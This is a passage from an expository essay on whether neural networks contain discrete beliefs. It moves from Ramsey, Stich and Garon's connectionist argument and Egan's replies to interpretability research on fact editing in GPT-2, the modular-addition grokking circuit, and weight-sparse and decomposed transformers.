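Stich had designed the syntactic theory for a mind that works like a conventional computer, combining separate items according to their form. He wrote in the same paper that neither his theory nor Fodor's would fit comfortably with connectionism, the approach that models the mind with neural networks. He, William Ramsey and Joseph Garon had already argued that if the mind works like these networks, it may contain no separate stored items for either theory to describe.

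## A network trained on sixteen sentences, and the editing of stored facts

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that if human memory works like a certain kind of neural network, there are no beliefs. They thought it too early to tell whether memory does work that way, and they expected some critics of neural networks to welcome the argument as a reason to reject such networks as models of the mind. Stich had argued earlier, from the case of Mrs T, that belief is too vague a notion for science. The 1990 argument is about how a system stores information, and it would apply even if every ascription of belief were precise.

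### What everyday psychology takes for granted

Folk psychology is the philosophers' name for our everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs and desires. Ramsey and colleagues hold that explaining people this way commits us to propositional modularity, their term for three claims about beliefs. First, beliefs are functionally discrete, meaning that a person can gain or lose one while the rest stay the same. For example, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Second, beliefs are semantically interpretable, meaning that each is the belief that something is so. We rely on this when we say that people who see a dog nearby usually come to believe that there is a dog nearby. Third, beliefs are causally active. They produce other beliefs and eventually behaviour, and one belief may have an effect on a particular occasion while another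 has none.

The last claim is the most demanding. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, and he infers the butler is lying. He may have relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. People ordinarily assume there is a fact about which of these beliefs he relied on.

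Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, qualifies the first claim. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also stops believing that he unplugged something, so beliefs probably come and go in small groups. She still grants that folk psychology is committed to something like propositional modularity.

Most earlier psychological models of memory fit this picture. In a semantic network, for instance, each remembered proposition has its own node, with labelled links to its concepts. A programmer can delete the node for "cats have paws" without changing anything else, or check whether a particular search ever reached that node.

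### A network with seventy-three numbers

Ramsey and colleagues built a network that had no such nodes. Network A had sixteen input units, four hidden units (units between the input and the output) and one output unit. Every unit was connected to every unit in the next layer, giving 68 weights. Each hidden and output unit also had a bias, a constant added to the sum of its weighted inputs, for a total of 73 adjustable numbers.

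The network's task was to sort sixteen sentences into true and false. Each sentence entered as sixteen digits, eight for the animal and eight for what it was supposed to have. These are three of the sixteen sentences, and one that the researchers saved for a second network:

| Sentence | Input code | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 00001111 | True |
| Dogs have fleas | 11000011 00111111 | True |
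| Cats have gills | 11001100 00000011 | False |
| Fish have eggs (second network only) | 11110000 11001000 | True |

Ten of the original sentences were true and six were false. The researchers trained the network with backpropagation, a standard training algorithm, until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network also correctly classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, though neither sentence was in the training set.

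Ramsey and colleagues found no part of this network that was the belief that dogs have fur. The input codes help show why. An input of 0 adds nothing to a hidden unit's sum, so only connections from inputs set to 1 carry a signal. In the code for "Dogs have fur", inputs 1, 2, 7, 8 and 13–16 are set to 1. "Dogs have fleas" sets all of these to 1 and two more besides. Every connection that carries a signal for the first sentence therefore carries one for the second, so nobody could remove the first sentence's connections without affecting the second's. Clouseau's question also has no clear meaning here. When the network responds to a sentence about cats, we can't sensibly ask whether its information about dogs' fur played a part, because the same weights hold both.

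The researchers then trained Network B in the same way on the sixteen sentences plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the extra sentence. Both networks, and any number of others trained on slightly longer or shorter lists, could model somebody who believes that dogs have fur. Ramsey and colleagues argue that these networks, described in terms of weights and units, have nothing in common that could appear in a scientific law. People who believe that dogs have fur are a natural group in folk psychology but not in the theory of such networks.

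### From the networks to the elimination of belief

The argument can be set out in steps.

1. Folk psychology describes beliefs as discrete, interpretable and causally active.
2. Networks like A and B contain no states that are all of these things.
3. So if the best theory of human memory describes it as a network of this kind, nothing in that theory can be identified with a belief.
4. When a better theory replaces an older one and contains nothing much like the things the older one described, we should conclude that those things don't exist.
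5. So if the best theory of human memory is of this kind, there are no beliefs.

The third step requires the network to be a theory of memory itself. If it described only the machinery that implements memory, as an account of a computer's chips describes the hardware that runs a word processor, beliefs might still appear in a higher-level psychological theory. Ramsey and colleagues therefore restrict their argument to networks that researchers offer as rivals to other psychological models.

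The argument is weakest at its fourth step. Chemists gave up phlogiston, the substance that burning things were supposed to release, when they found a better account of burning. But Copernicus showed that Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets without showing that the planets Ptolemy described don't exist. Ramsey and colleagues concede that nobody has a general rule for telling these cases apart, and that deciding whether beliefs are more like phlogiston or more like planets is a judgement call.

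Stich soon came to think that this was a serious problem. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, a reply to the philosopher Andy Clark, he observes that getting from "folk psychology says many false things about beliefs" to "there are no beliefs" requires a theory of what the word "belief" refers to. If a term refers only to things that fit nearly everything we say about them, then a few mistakes are enough to show that almost anything doesn't exist. If it refers to whatever we were talking about all along, however poorly we understood it, then even phlogiston might turn out to exist, as oxygen. Stich had once hoped that the right theory was somewhere in between. He now suspected that there was no right theory for cases like this, and that "beliefs do not exist" is probably neither true nor false.

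Even if Stich is right about that, the second step still matters for interpretability, because it is a claim about what one can find inside a network.

### Looking for the belief in activations

Some critics suggested that Ramsey and colleagues had looked in the wrong place. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take on an activation pattern, which the researchers write as (21, 75, 73, 12). Gary Cottrell, Adrian Cussins and others proposed that this pattern is how the network encodes the sentence. Each sentence has its own pattern, so the patterns appear fully discrete.

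Ramsey and colleagues reply that a pattern of activation doesn't last long enough to be a belief. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though you may not have thought about it until now. The pattern exists only while the network is processing the sentence. The hidden layer can also have only one pattern at a time, whereas a person has many beliefs at once.

The philosopher Andy Clark, in *Dealing in Futures*, makes a related suggestion in reply to Paul and Patricia Churchland, who also thought that neural networks threaten folk psychology. If a network has a distinct region of activation space for the fact that a mouse is eating sesame seeds, Clark finds it hard to see why that region doesn't correspond to the belief. But he doubts that single networks contain such regions. He thinks everyday beliefs are more likely to correspond to skills of a whole creature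 with many cooperating networks, none of which represents anything as familiar as a mouse eating seeds.

Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, develops the idea of regions in more detail. In his account, the vehicles of content in simple networks are clusters of nearby activation patterns that different inputs produce. A cluster is a more stable unit than a single pattern, but using clusters means that researchers cannot finish the formal description before ascribing content. They need samples from outside the network to find the clusters, and the choice of clusters is justified only by the useful ascriptions of content it makes possible. Shea concludes that theories of a network's syntax and of its content have to develop together.

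Another answer to the kangaroo problem is that the lasting belief is a disposition to produce the right pattern when the network is given the sentence. The network has this disposition even when idle, just as a sugar lump is soluble even when dry. Ramsey and colleagues accept that the disposition lasts, but say that it isn't discrete. The weights that dispose the network to one response also dispose it to the others, so we still can't say that one disposition was active and another wasn't.

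### Finding discreteness through causes

Clark proposed a way to tell whether a particular belief caused an action. As Stich reports his view, a belief caused an action if the person wouldn't have acted without it. Somebody who sees a car crash and dials 999 wouldn't have dialled without believing that there had been a crash, but would have dialled without believing that cats have fur. This test doesn't require a separate part of the brain for each belief.

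Stich uses the example of Clouseau to object to Clark's test. Suppose that Clouseau reached his conclusion only through his belief about the train. Without that belief, he might well have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test then implies that the belief about the train did not cause the inference, although it did. This is a good objection, because people often have more than one route to a conclusion, and the test gives wrong answers when they do. The test could still be useful when there is only one route.

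In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, Forster and Saidel describe a network intended as a counterexample to the claim that if the connections encoding one representation are active, every other representation they encode is active too. Egan cites the network as a simple distributed one in which one can add or delete a single representation.

The codes in the 1990 paper allow something similar. Inputs 9 and 10 are 0 for all sixteen original sentences and 1 for "Fish have eggs". Someone could change only the eight weights leading from those two inputs in the trained Network A. The sixteen old answers would stay the same, since these connections carry no signal for them. The new weights could push each hidden unit towards whichever extreme raises the output, which would be enough to take "Fish have eggs" above 0.9. So the widespread differences between Networks A and B came from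 training the second network separately, and they don't show that one sentence can't be added by itself.

But if the new weights are very large, they will outweigh the signal that distinguishes dogs from fish, and the altered network will also accept "Dogs have eggs". We might then say that the change has added the belief that animals have eggs, or only a habit of accepting any sentence with "eggs" in it. A defender of the 1990 argument could also object that weights reserved for one sentence are the kind of local storage that the argument set aside. Both objections also apply to language models, in which researchers have tried to make the same kind of change on a much larger scale.

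### Whether belief ever required discrete parts

Egan accepts that beliefs are discrete and causally active, but denies that whatever realises them must also be discrete, because folk psychology describes beliefs at its own level and not how the brain realises them. She compares beliefs to genes, which can have a distinct effect on an organism even if the chemical structures that realise them have no distinct role in biochemistry. Her example, the gene for sickle cell anaemia, does not illustrate this well, because biochemists can identify the single letter of DNA that makes the difference. She also rejects the demand for a single account of lasting and active beliefs. A network's learning history and connection strengths might explain lasting beliefs, while its current activations might explain active ones.

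Bogdan (1993), in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, likewise denies that everyday psychology is committed to any definite architecture of the mind. He had argued earlier that it is a social practice of coding, using and sharing information about other people, not an empirical theory of the mind.

These replies defend the idea that networks have beliefs, but they make it less useful for interpretability. If belief requires nothing discrete in the weights, then failing to find a discrete part is no evidence that a network lacks the belief, and ascribing a belief to a language model doesn't tell us where to look for it or how to change it.

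### Standing beliefs and active judgements in a language model

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, draws a distinction much like Egan's. A person's belief that Paris is the capital of France is dispositional, or standing, because they hold it even when asleep. A judgement they are making now, such as that France has won more medals than Australia, is occurrent, or active. Chalmers suggests that a neural network would encode standing beliefs in its weights and active judgements in its activations. He allows that words such as "model" may suit AI systems better than "belief", since it is controversial whether they have minds.

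On this view, a language model's standing belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris would be somewhere in its weights. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed causal tracing, a method that helps to look for it. They worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights and is tiny by present standards. Causal tracing runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of".

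1. On the first run, the researcher leaves the prompt alone and records the activations and the probability of "Paris" as the next word.
2. On the second run, the researcher adds random noise to the numbers that encode "Eiffel Tower". The model no longer has clear information about which building the prompt concerns, and the probability of "Paris" falls.
3. On the third run, the noise stays, but the researcher restores one activation state from the first run, at one position in the text and one layer, and lets the model compute everything after it.

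Suppose the probability of "Paris" is 0.8 on the first run, 0.1 on the second and 0.5 on the third. Restoring that state then recovers 0.4 of the 0.7 that the noise removed. Repeating the third run for every position and layer shows which states matter most.

Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over many facts and found two important regions. One was in the late layers at the end of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the model is about to produce its answer there. The other was in the middle layers at the last piece of the subject's name, in this case "Tower". Much of the effect there came from the feed-forward blocks, which process each position in the text separately. Meng and colleagues concluded that these blocks retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes its name.

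In Chalmers's terms, the map shows active states. It shows where information about the tower passes through the model on this prompt. To infer a standing belief from this, we have to assume that the weights that produce those activations are the ones that store the fact. The method also tests only whether restoring a state is enough to bring the answer back, not whether the model needed that state. If the model has a second route to "Paris", as Clouseau had a second route to his conclusion, we can't tell from the map alone which one it normally uses.

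### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Meng and colleagues next tried to change the fact. Their editing method, ROME, treats one weight matrix in a feed-forward block as a memory that maps keys to values. The key is the list of activations that the matrix receives when the model processes the subject's name. The value is the list that the matrix produces from the key, and it carries information about the subject to later layers. If W is the matrix and k is the key for the Eiffel Tower, the value before the edit is Wk.

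The researcher first searches for a new value v that makes the model continue the prompt with "Rome". The next step is to replace W with

W′ = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ,

where u is a list of numbers chosen so that uᵀk = 1. On the key for the Eiffel Tower, the new matrix gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v, as intended. For any other key k₂, the output changes by (v − Wk) multiplied by uᵀk₂. The method uses statistics from ordinary text to choose a u that keeps this number small for most other keys. It can't generally make it zero for all of them, because a model has many more subjects than the matrix has independent directions.

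The edit targets one fact, but it can alter every entry in the matrix, about ten million of them in GPT-2 XL. This is roughly what Egan said could happen, with a single change at the level of facts and a scattered one at the level of weights. In the original tests, the edited model usually preferred the new answer even when the researchers reworded the prompt. By Ramsey and colleagues' first condition, that is some evidence that a language model's facts can be changed one at a time.

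Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether a successful edit shows that the edited weights had contained the belief that the tower is in Paris. For each fact, they compared how strongly causal tracing pointed to a layer with how well an edit at that layer worked. The two were almost unrelated. Edits often succeeded in layers where tracing had found little, and the choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing results did.

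This can happen because the layers of a transformer all add to a shared channel, so a change at one layer can override information that another supplies. Tracing might still correctly identify where the unedited model retrieves the fact. But a successful edit shows that the changed weights can control the answer, which doesn't imply that they were the old belief.

### How far the new fact spreads

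The original tests of rewording were also rather easy. Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, retested several editing methods under conditions closer to ordinary question answering. The methods succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with 96.8% in earlier reports, mainly because the earlier tests had fed the model parts of the correct answer while it was answering. When the researchers made a thousand edits one after another, the methods failed badly. This failure bears on discreteness because we would expect it if each edit slightly disturbed weights that other facts share, as in Network A.

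Edits can also spread too far. In *Detecting Edit Failures in Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues (2023) used ROME to change a model's stored location for the Louvre to Rome. When a prompt mentioned the Louvre before asking about Barack Obama's birthplace, the edited model tended to give Rome as his birthplace too. This resembles the altered Network A that accepts "Dogs have eggs". A person who believed that the Louvre was in Rome wouldn't conclude anything about Obama, so "believes that the Louvre is in Rome" is a poor description of what the edit put into the weights. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) found a similar weakness in leading methods, which failed on simple negated questions. This suggests that they had strengthened a link between a name and an answer regardless of what the rest of the sentence meant.

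Language models can fail on reversed questions even when no fact has been edited. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund et al., 2023) reported that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. Edits made with ROME are likely to fail in a similar way, because ROME's key comes from the name "Eiffel Tower" and the question "Which famous iron tower is in Rome?" may never produce that key.

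This counts to some degree against calling the stored pattern a belief. People also recall some facts more easily in one direction, such as vocabulary learned from flashcards, and we still say they believe those facts. But a person who has just said that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome can usually answer the reversed question. If a model can't, then "a link from this name to this city" describes the weights more accurately than "the belief that the tower is in Rome", because a belief should be equally usable in both directions.

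The last kind of failure is that an edit doesn't change other facts that should follow from it. If a researcher adds the fact that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son, the model should also treat him as the brother of Lily-Rose Depp, Johnny's daughter. Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested about 5,000 edits for such effects and found that the editing methods often failed to produce them. Some of these failures may arise because it isn't always clear what should follow from an edit. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, perhaps somebody moved it, or perhaps it was built for an exhibition there. A person who came to believe it was in Rome would also have views about how it got there, which an edit to one matrix doesn't supply.

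Cohen and colleagues also tried stating the new fact in the prompt without changing the weights. This simple method did best at getting the consequences right. The models could therefore draw many of the right conclusions when the fact was present in their activations, but not when it was present only as a change to the weights. Clouseau, by contrast, had held his belief about the train for some time without thinking about it, and he could still use it as a premise when the butler gave his alibi.

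## The modular addition network: a formal description worked out in full

Nobody has a full account of how GPT-2 XL works, so it is hard to check a claim that some of its weights store a particular fact. Researchers have come much closer to a full account of a small transformer that adds numbers modulo 113, which means adding them and keeping only the remainder after dividing by 113. Hours on a clock work the same way with 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock.

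Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained this network and worked out its method. The input has the form "a b =", where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 112. An attention layer brings information about a and b to the position of the equals sign, and a feed-forward block of 512 units processes it. The network then outputs a score for each of the 113 possible answers, and the one with the highest score counts as its answer. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got these right but did badly on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late improvement grokking.

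### From numbers to angles and back

The network turns each number into an angle, adds the angles, and finds the answer whose angle matches the total.

1. For each input number, the network looks up a list of 128 values. Weighted sums of these values give cos(wa) and sin(wa) for the first number, and cos(wb) and sin(wb) for the second. Here w = 2πk/113. The whole number k is the frequency, which is how many times the angle goes round the circle as the number runs through all 113 values.
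2. The attention layer and the feed-forward block combine these values according to two trigonometric identities: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns, so the score is highest when a + b − c is a multiple of 113.

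The sum 5 + 4 modulo 7 can be done by hand, with k = 1 and w = 2π/7. The cosine and sine for 5 are −0.22 and −0.97, and those for 4 are −0.90 and −0.43. The second step gives a cosine of (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22 and a sine of (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97. The third step gives each candidate c a score of cos(2π(9 − c)/7).

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
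| 9 − c | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The highest score is at c = 2, which is the remainder when 9 is divided by 7.

With 113 numbers, a single frequency would give the right answer a score of 1 and two wrong answers a score of 0.998. The trained network adds up the scores from five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), whose waves peak together only at the right answer. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the number next to it would score about −2.

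### Evidence from weights and ablations

Nanda and colleagues found these frequencies by applying a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into regular waves, to the weights that turn numbers into lists of values. Only six frequencies stood out, and the rest of the network used five of them. The combined weights leading from the 512 units to the scores consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder was under 0.55% of the size of the whole. Along these directions, the cosines and sines of w(a + b) explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the units' activations.

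The ablations are stronger evidence. Nanda and colleagues measured the effect of each one on the loss, which is lower when the network gives the right answers more probability. The intact network's loss was about 0.00000024. When they removed everything in the units' activations except the ten directions, the loss fell by half. When they removed the ten directions and kept everything else, it rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers the same probability. They also replaced 433 of the 512 units with simple formulas that each used a single frequency. The loss rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change.

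The formal description also explained the grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would have done at earlier stages of training if it had used only the five frequencies. This measure began to improve after about 1,400 passes, thousands of passes before the network did better on new sums. Training also penalised large weights, and the sudden improvement came when this penalty removed the memorised answers. There may have been no moment when the network started to add, just as there was no moment when Mrs T stopped believing that McKinley was assassinated, but in the network's case the researchers could measure the gradual change.

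### Different methods for the same sums

Another network can give the same answers by a different method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59. One with standard attention used the method above, which they call the Clock. Another, whose attention was constant whatever the input, used a method they call the Pizza. It also places the numbers on a circle, but it then takes the point halfway between the two inputs. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which line, or which pair of opposite pizza slices, the midpoint is in. The score is

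|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are.

In the example with 7 numbers, 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 both come to 2. The Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for both sums. The Pizza gives it 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 6 + 3, because 6 and 3 are almost opposite each other on the circle and their midpoint is close to the centre. When Zhong and colleagues limited the constant-attention network to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. The network got 32.8% of sums right with a single circle and 91.4% with three, because the circles compensate for one another's weaknesses. The Clock network got every sum right with three circles.

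The description "it represents numbers as points on a circle and adds them" is true of both networks, but unlike the formulas, it can't be used to predict which sums a damaged copy will get wrong.

Whether these are two methods depends on how much detail we include. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Under that theorem, several remainders can together identify a number. For example, 5 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 4. Each group of units in the networks narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and the right answer is the candidate that appears in every group's set. A researcher has to choose a level of description before asking whether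 two networks contain the same circuit, as the syntactic theorist did with people's beliefs.

Researchers also have to choose the right mathematics. Earlier work on multiplication modulo a prime found that the networks used every frequency, which suggested a less interpretable method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this finding to a Fourier transform that suits addition, and uses one that suits multiplication instead. In effect, this arranges the numbers as powers of a fixed number, so that multiplying them means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 5 is 3⁵ and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁹. Since 3⁶ is 1, this equals 3³, which is 6. With the new transform, the same weights in a network that multiplies modulo 113 show only a few frequencies, which gives a formal description that people can follow.

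### Whether anything in the network represents the number 5

Nanda and colleagues describe the network partly in terms of content, writing, for example, that it forms "a representation of a + b". The formal description doesn't need this phrase, though it seems harmless to say that a list of 128 values represents the number 5. The network has 113 input slots, and switching on slot 5 produces a list of values, which affects later values and finally the 113 output slots. None of this would change if someone replaced the numerals on the slots with the names of 113 colours.

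The network's workings also don't determine which number slot 5 represents. We say it represents 5 because the researchers use it that way. In the version with 7 slots, we could instead let each slot stand for double its label, modulo 7. Slot 5 then stands for 3 and slot 4 for 1. The network responds to them with slot 2, which now stands for 4, the sum of 3 and 1. The same relabeling works with 113 slots and any multiplier from 1 to 112, so there are at least 112 ways of assigning numbers to the slots that make the network a perfect adder.

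The 7-slot network could also be part of a calendar app. If Sunday is 0, then 5 is Friday, and four days after Friday is Tuesday, or 2. Slot 5 would represent Friday in the app and the number 5 in a maths lesson, although the network's weights and activations would be the same in both.

### Egan's distinction between theory and gloss

Egan thinks that cases like this don't threaten a science of the mind. In *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, Orlandi (2026) describes the account in Egan's book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) as an alternative to both realism and fictionalism about representation. In her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan argues that a state can represent something without standing in any special relation to it, and that a state of the same kind could have had a different content or none at all.

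Egan's simplest example is also a system that adds. A theorist maps the system's physical states to numbers so that the state produced by two inputs always maps to the sum of the inputs' numbers. We can then say that the states represent these numbers, which she calls mathematical contents. The mapping is justified if it captures the causal organisation that enables the system to add, and she sees little point in asking whether the states *really* represent the numbers. This seems right for the modular addition network, since 112 mappings capture its causal organisation equally well and it makes no difference which one we choose.

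On Egan's account, a computational theory specifies the mathematical function, the algorithm that computes it, the structures and processes involved, and how the physical system realises them. It also includes what she calls an ecological component, general facts about the system's normal surroundings. In the calendar app, one such fact is that slot 5 normally comes on when it is Friday. Together with the mathematics, this fact explains why the app usually gives the right day. The further claim that slot 5 represents Friday is a gloss on the theory.

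Egan argued against Stich that one use of a gloss is to connect a theory with the ability it is supposed to explain. Here the ability is telling what day it will be, which we already describe in terms of content. As with the smoke alarm and the sawdust, the gloss also lets us say that the app has made a mistake, as when the phone's clock is wrong and slot 5 comes on when it is Thursday. So Egan, like Stich, keeps content out of the theory itself, but she doesn't ask scientists to stop using it.

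Some critics think even the mathematical function is too much to attribute to a physical system. *Author's Reply to Frances Egan* repeats the charge, from *The Idealized Mind* (2025), that Egan confuses a computational model with the system it describes. Egan denies this, and asks whether the argument is also meant for artificial systems or whether brains are especially noisy. The modular addition network is a useful test. A sum of cosines explains 95% of the variance in its scores, and using this formula in place of the real scores reduces the loss, so the formula describes a slightly better adder than the one the researchers trained. The description is idealised even here, but the researchers can measure by how much, which is seldom possible with a brain.

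### Finding the vehicles without using content

Egan is a realist about vehicles and a pragmatist about content. She thinks the brain structures that do the computing are really there, while their contents depend partly on what the theorist wants to explain. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, argue that these positions don't fit together. The brain is full of signals, and nobody can tell by looking which of them are vehicles. Neuroscientists therefore start with something they think the brain represents, such as a feature of a stimulus, and look for activity that correlates with it. They then revise the content, the vehicle and the supposed computation together, and may decide that the vehicle is the timing of a cell's signals rather than their rate, or a whole population of cells rather than a single one. Mace and Roskies argue that if neuroscientists rely this heavily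 on content to find vehicles, content is part of the science and more than a gloss.

They accept that a finished theory might describe a piece of brain tissue in purely causal terms, but think that a philosophy of neuroscience should also cover the work that leads up to it. They expect Egan's view to collapse into either pragmatism about both vehicles and content or realism about both. They cite the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta as an example of a pragmatist. Although Chirimuuta criticizes Egan's view in *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal*, she finds much to agree with in Egan's book and has long suspected that something is wrong with attempts to explain intentionality in naturalistic terms.

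Egan, in *Author’s Reply to Mace and Roskies*, answers that a feature of a stimulus is one of the objective facts that help determine content, rather than a content itself, and that its causal relation to the vehicle is an essential part of her theory. A scientist may begin by supposing that certain cells represent edges, but this is a placeholder she can revise once she knows what the cells respond to. A content can help her find the vehicle without being essential to it. Egan adds that scientists want their theories to hold even in settings where the original gloss makes no sense.

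The discovery of the circuit for modular addition partly supports both sides. The Fourier transform revealed a few clear frequencies only because Nanda and colleagues put the slots in numerical order. With the same weights in a random order, they would have seen no waves. They knew the order because they knew which number each slot stood for, so content guided the search, as Mace and Roskies would expect. But once they had the ten directions, anyone could check them by removing them and seeing how the output changed, without knowing that the slots stood for numbers. Egan's distinction between what helps researchers discover a vehicle and what belongs in the finished theory of it holds up well here.

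A reader of Egan's summary objected that the explanation is intentional from the start, because calling something a prey-catching mechanism already interprets it. Egan grants that scientists use intentional terms to describe what they want to explain, but denies that the explanation must be intentional too. Her example is a state in a frog that correlates equally well with flies, food and small dark moving things. A scientist might choose "fly" to explain the frog's place in its environment, "food" to explain how it survives, or "small dark moving thing" to explain how it catches its prey.

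Her reply to Mace and Roskies is most convincing when there is a finished theory to compare with the placeholder, but there usually isn't one for larger networks.

### Networks with few connections

Training a simpler network can make a formal description easier to finish. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero, leaving about one weight in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. They wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code, and looked for the smallest part of the network that could do each one. These parts were about 16 times smaller than the corresponding parts of ordinary networks that predict code equally well.

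In one task, the model must close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Gao and colleagues traced this to a circuit with 12 nodes and 9 connections. Channel 985 is positive on both kinds of opening mark, and channel 460 is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. An attention head uses channel 985 to find the opening mark and copies the value of channel 460 to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The researchers label the channels "quote detector" and "quote type classifier", but they also give the channel numbers and connections, so a reader could follow the circuit without the labels.

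Gao and colleagues' circuit for nested lists shows what the formal details add. The model has to close a list with either one bracket or two, and the researchers say that one of its channels encodes how deeply the list is nested. The channel's value is an average, over all the preceding text, of a signal that comes on at each opening bracket. The researchers therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability. The label "nesting depth" alone would not have been enough to predict it. Once we know about the failure, we could describe the same circuit as misrepresenting the depth of long lists or as correctly representing how common opening brackets have been.

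Gao and colleagues judge each circuit by how well it does its own task and don't estimate what share of the models' overall behaviour they can explain. They interpreted three of the circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, and chose those three because they looked simple. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines individual weights and finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones in such networks make sense on their own, far more than in ordinary networks. But weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable systems.

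### Taking an ordinary network apart

The alternative is to split up the weights of a normally trained network. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, did this for a language model with 67 million parameters, far smaller than GPT-2 XL. They rewrote each of 24 weight matrices as a sum of simple matrices, each of which reads the activations along one direction and writes to another, like the change ROME makes to edit a fact. The model used about 10,000 of these parts in all, and about 205 at any one position in a text.

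The parts have formal names, such as 1.attn.k:218 for part 218 of the matrix that computes attention keys in layer 1. An automated method then labels the parts based on the text that activates them, and the researchers' explanations are mostly in terms of content. The intruder test, a standard check on such parts, also depends on content. A judge sees several passages that activate a part and one that doesn't, and has to pick out the odd one. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which uses the same test for a newer method, warns that a set of parts can score well even if they all mean the same thing.

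To estimate how much of the model they had captured, Bushnaq and colleagues ran it with only the parts that their method marked as important for each piece of text, or with the other parts randomly weakened. The reduced model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8% to 27% of its training. This comparison measures how well the parts reproduce the model. The researchers have explained much less of it, since they studied only a handful of behaviours and call their explanations incomplete.

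One of these behaviours was predicting "her" after "The princess lost", which the model does with a probability of 0.586. Six parts were enough to raise this to 0.895. Four of them seem to carry what the researchers call "femaleness" forward from "princess", and the other two respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. This explanation does not seem to be complete, because the probability fell below 0.0005 when the researchers adjusted the supposedly irrelevant parts in the most damaging way they could find. A version with 150 parts held up much better, at 0.443, but they did not try to explain all of it.

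This is a reason to be cautious about ablations in general. Much of the evidence for the modular addition circuit also came from removing everything else at once and finding that the network did better. Even so, the evidence for that circuit is stronger, because Nanda and colleagues also removed the other frequencies one at a time without hurting performance, and because the network has only 12,769 possible inputs, so unexpected behavior is less likely to go unnoticed.

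Bushnaq and colleagues found similar pathways for "The prince lost his crown". The four parts that carry information forward from "prince" are active in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones, so "maleness" is an imprecise label for what they carry. When the researchers ran the princess sentence using only the six parts from the prince sentence, the model predicted "his". They suggest that the model defaults to male pronouns unless something counteracts it. "Femaleness" is also an imprecise label for the princess pathway, because one of its parts is active both on women's names and in scientific writing that has nothing to do with women.

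## Othello-GPT: rival contents for the same internal state

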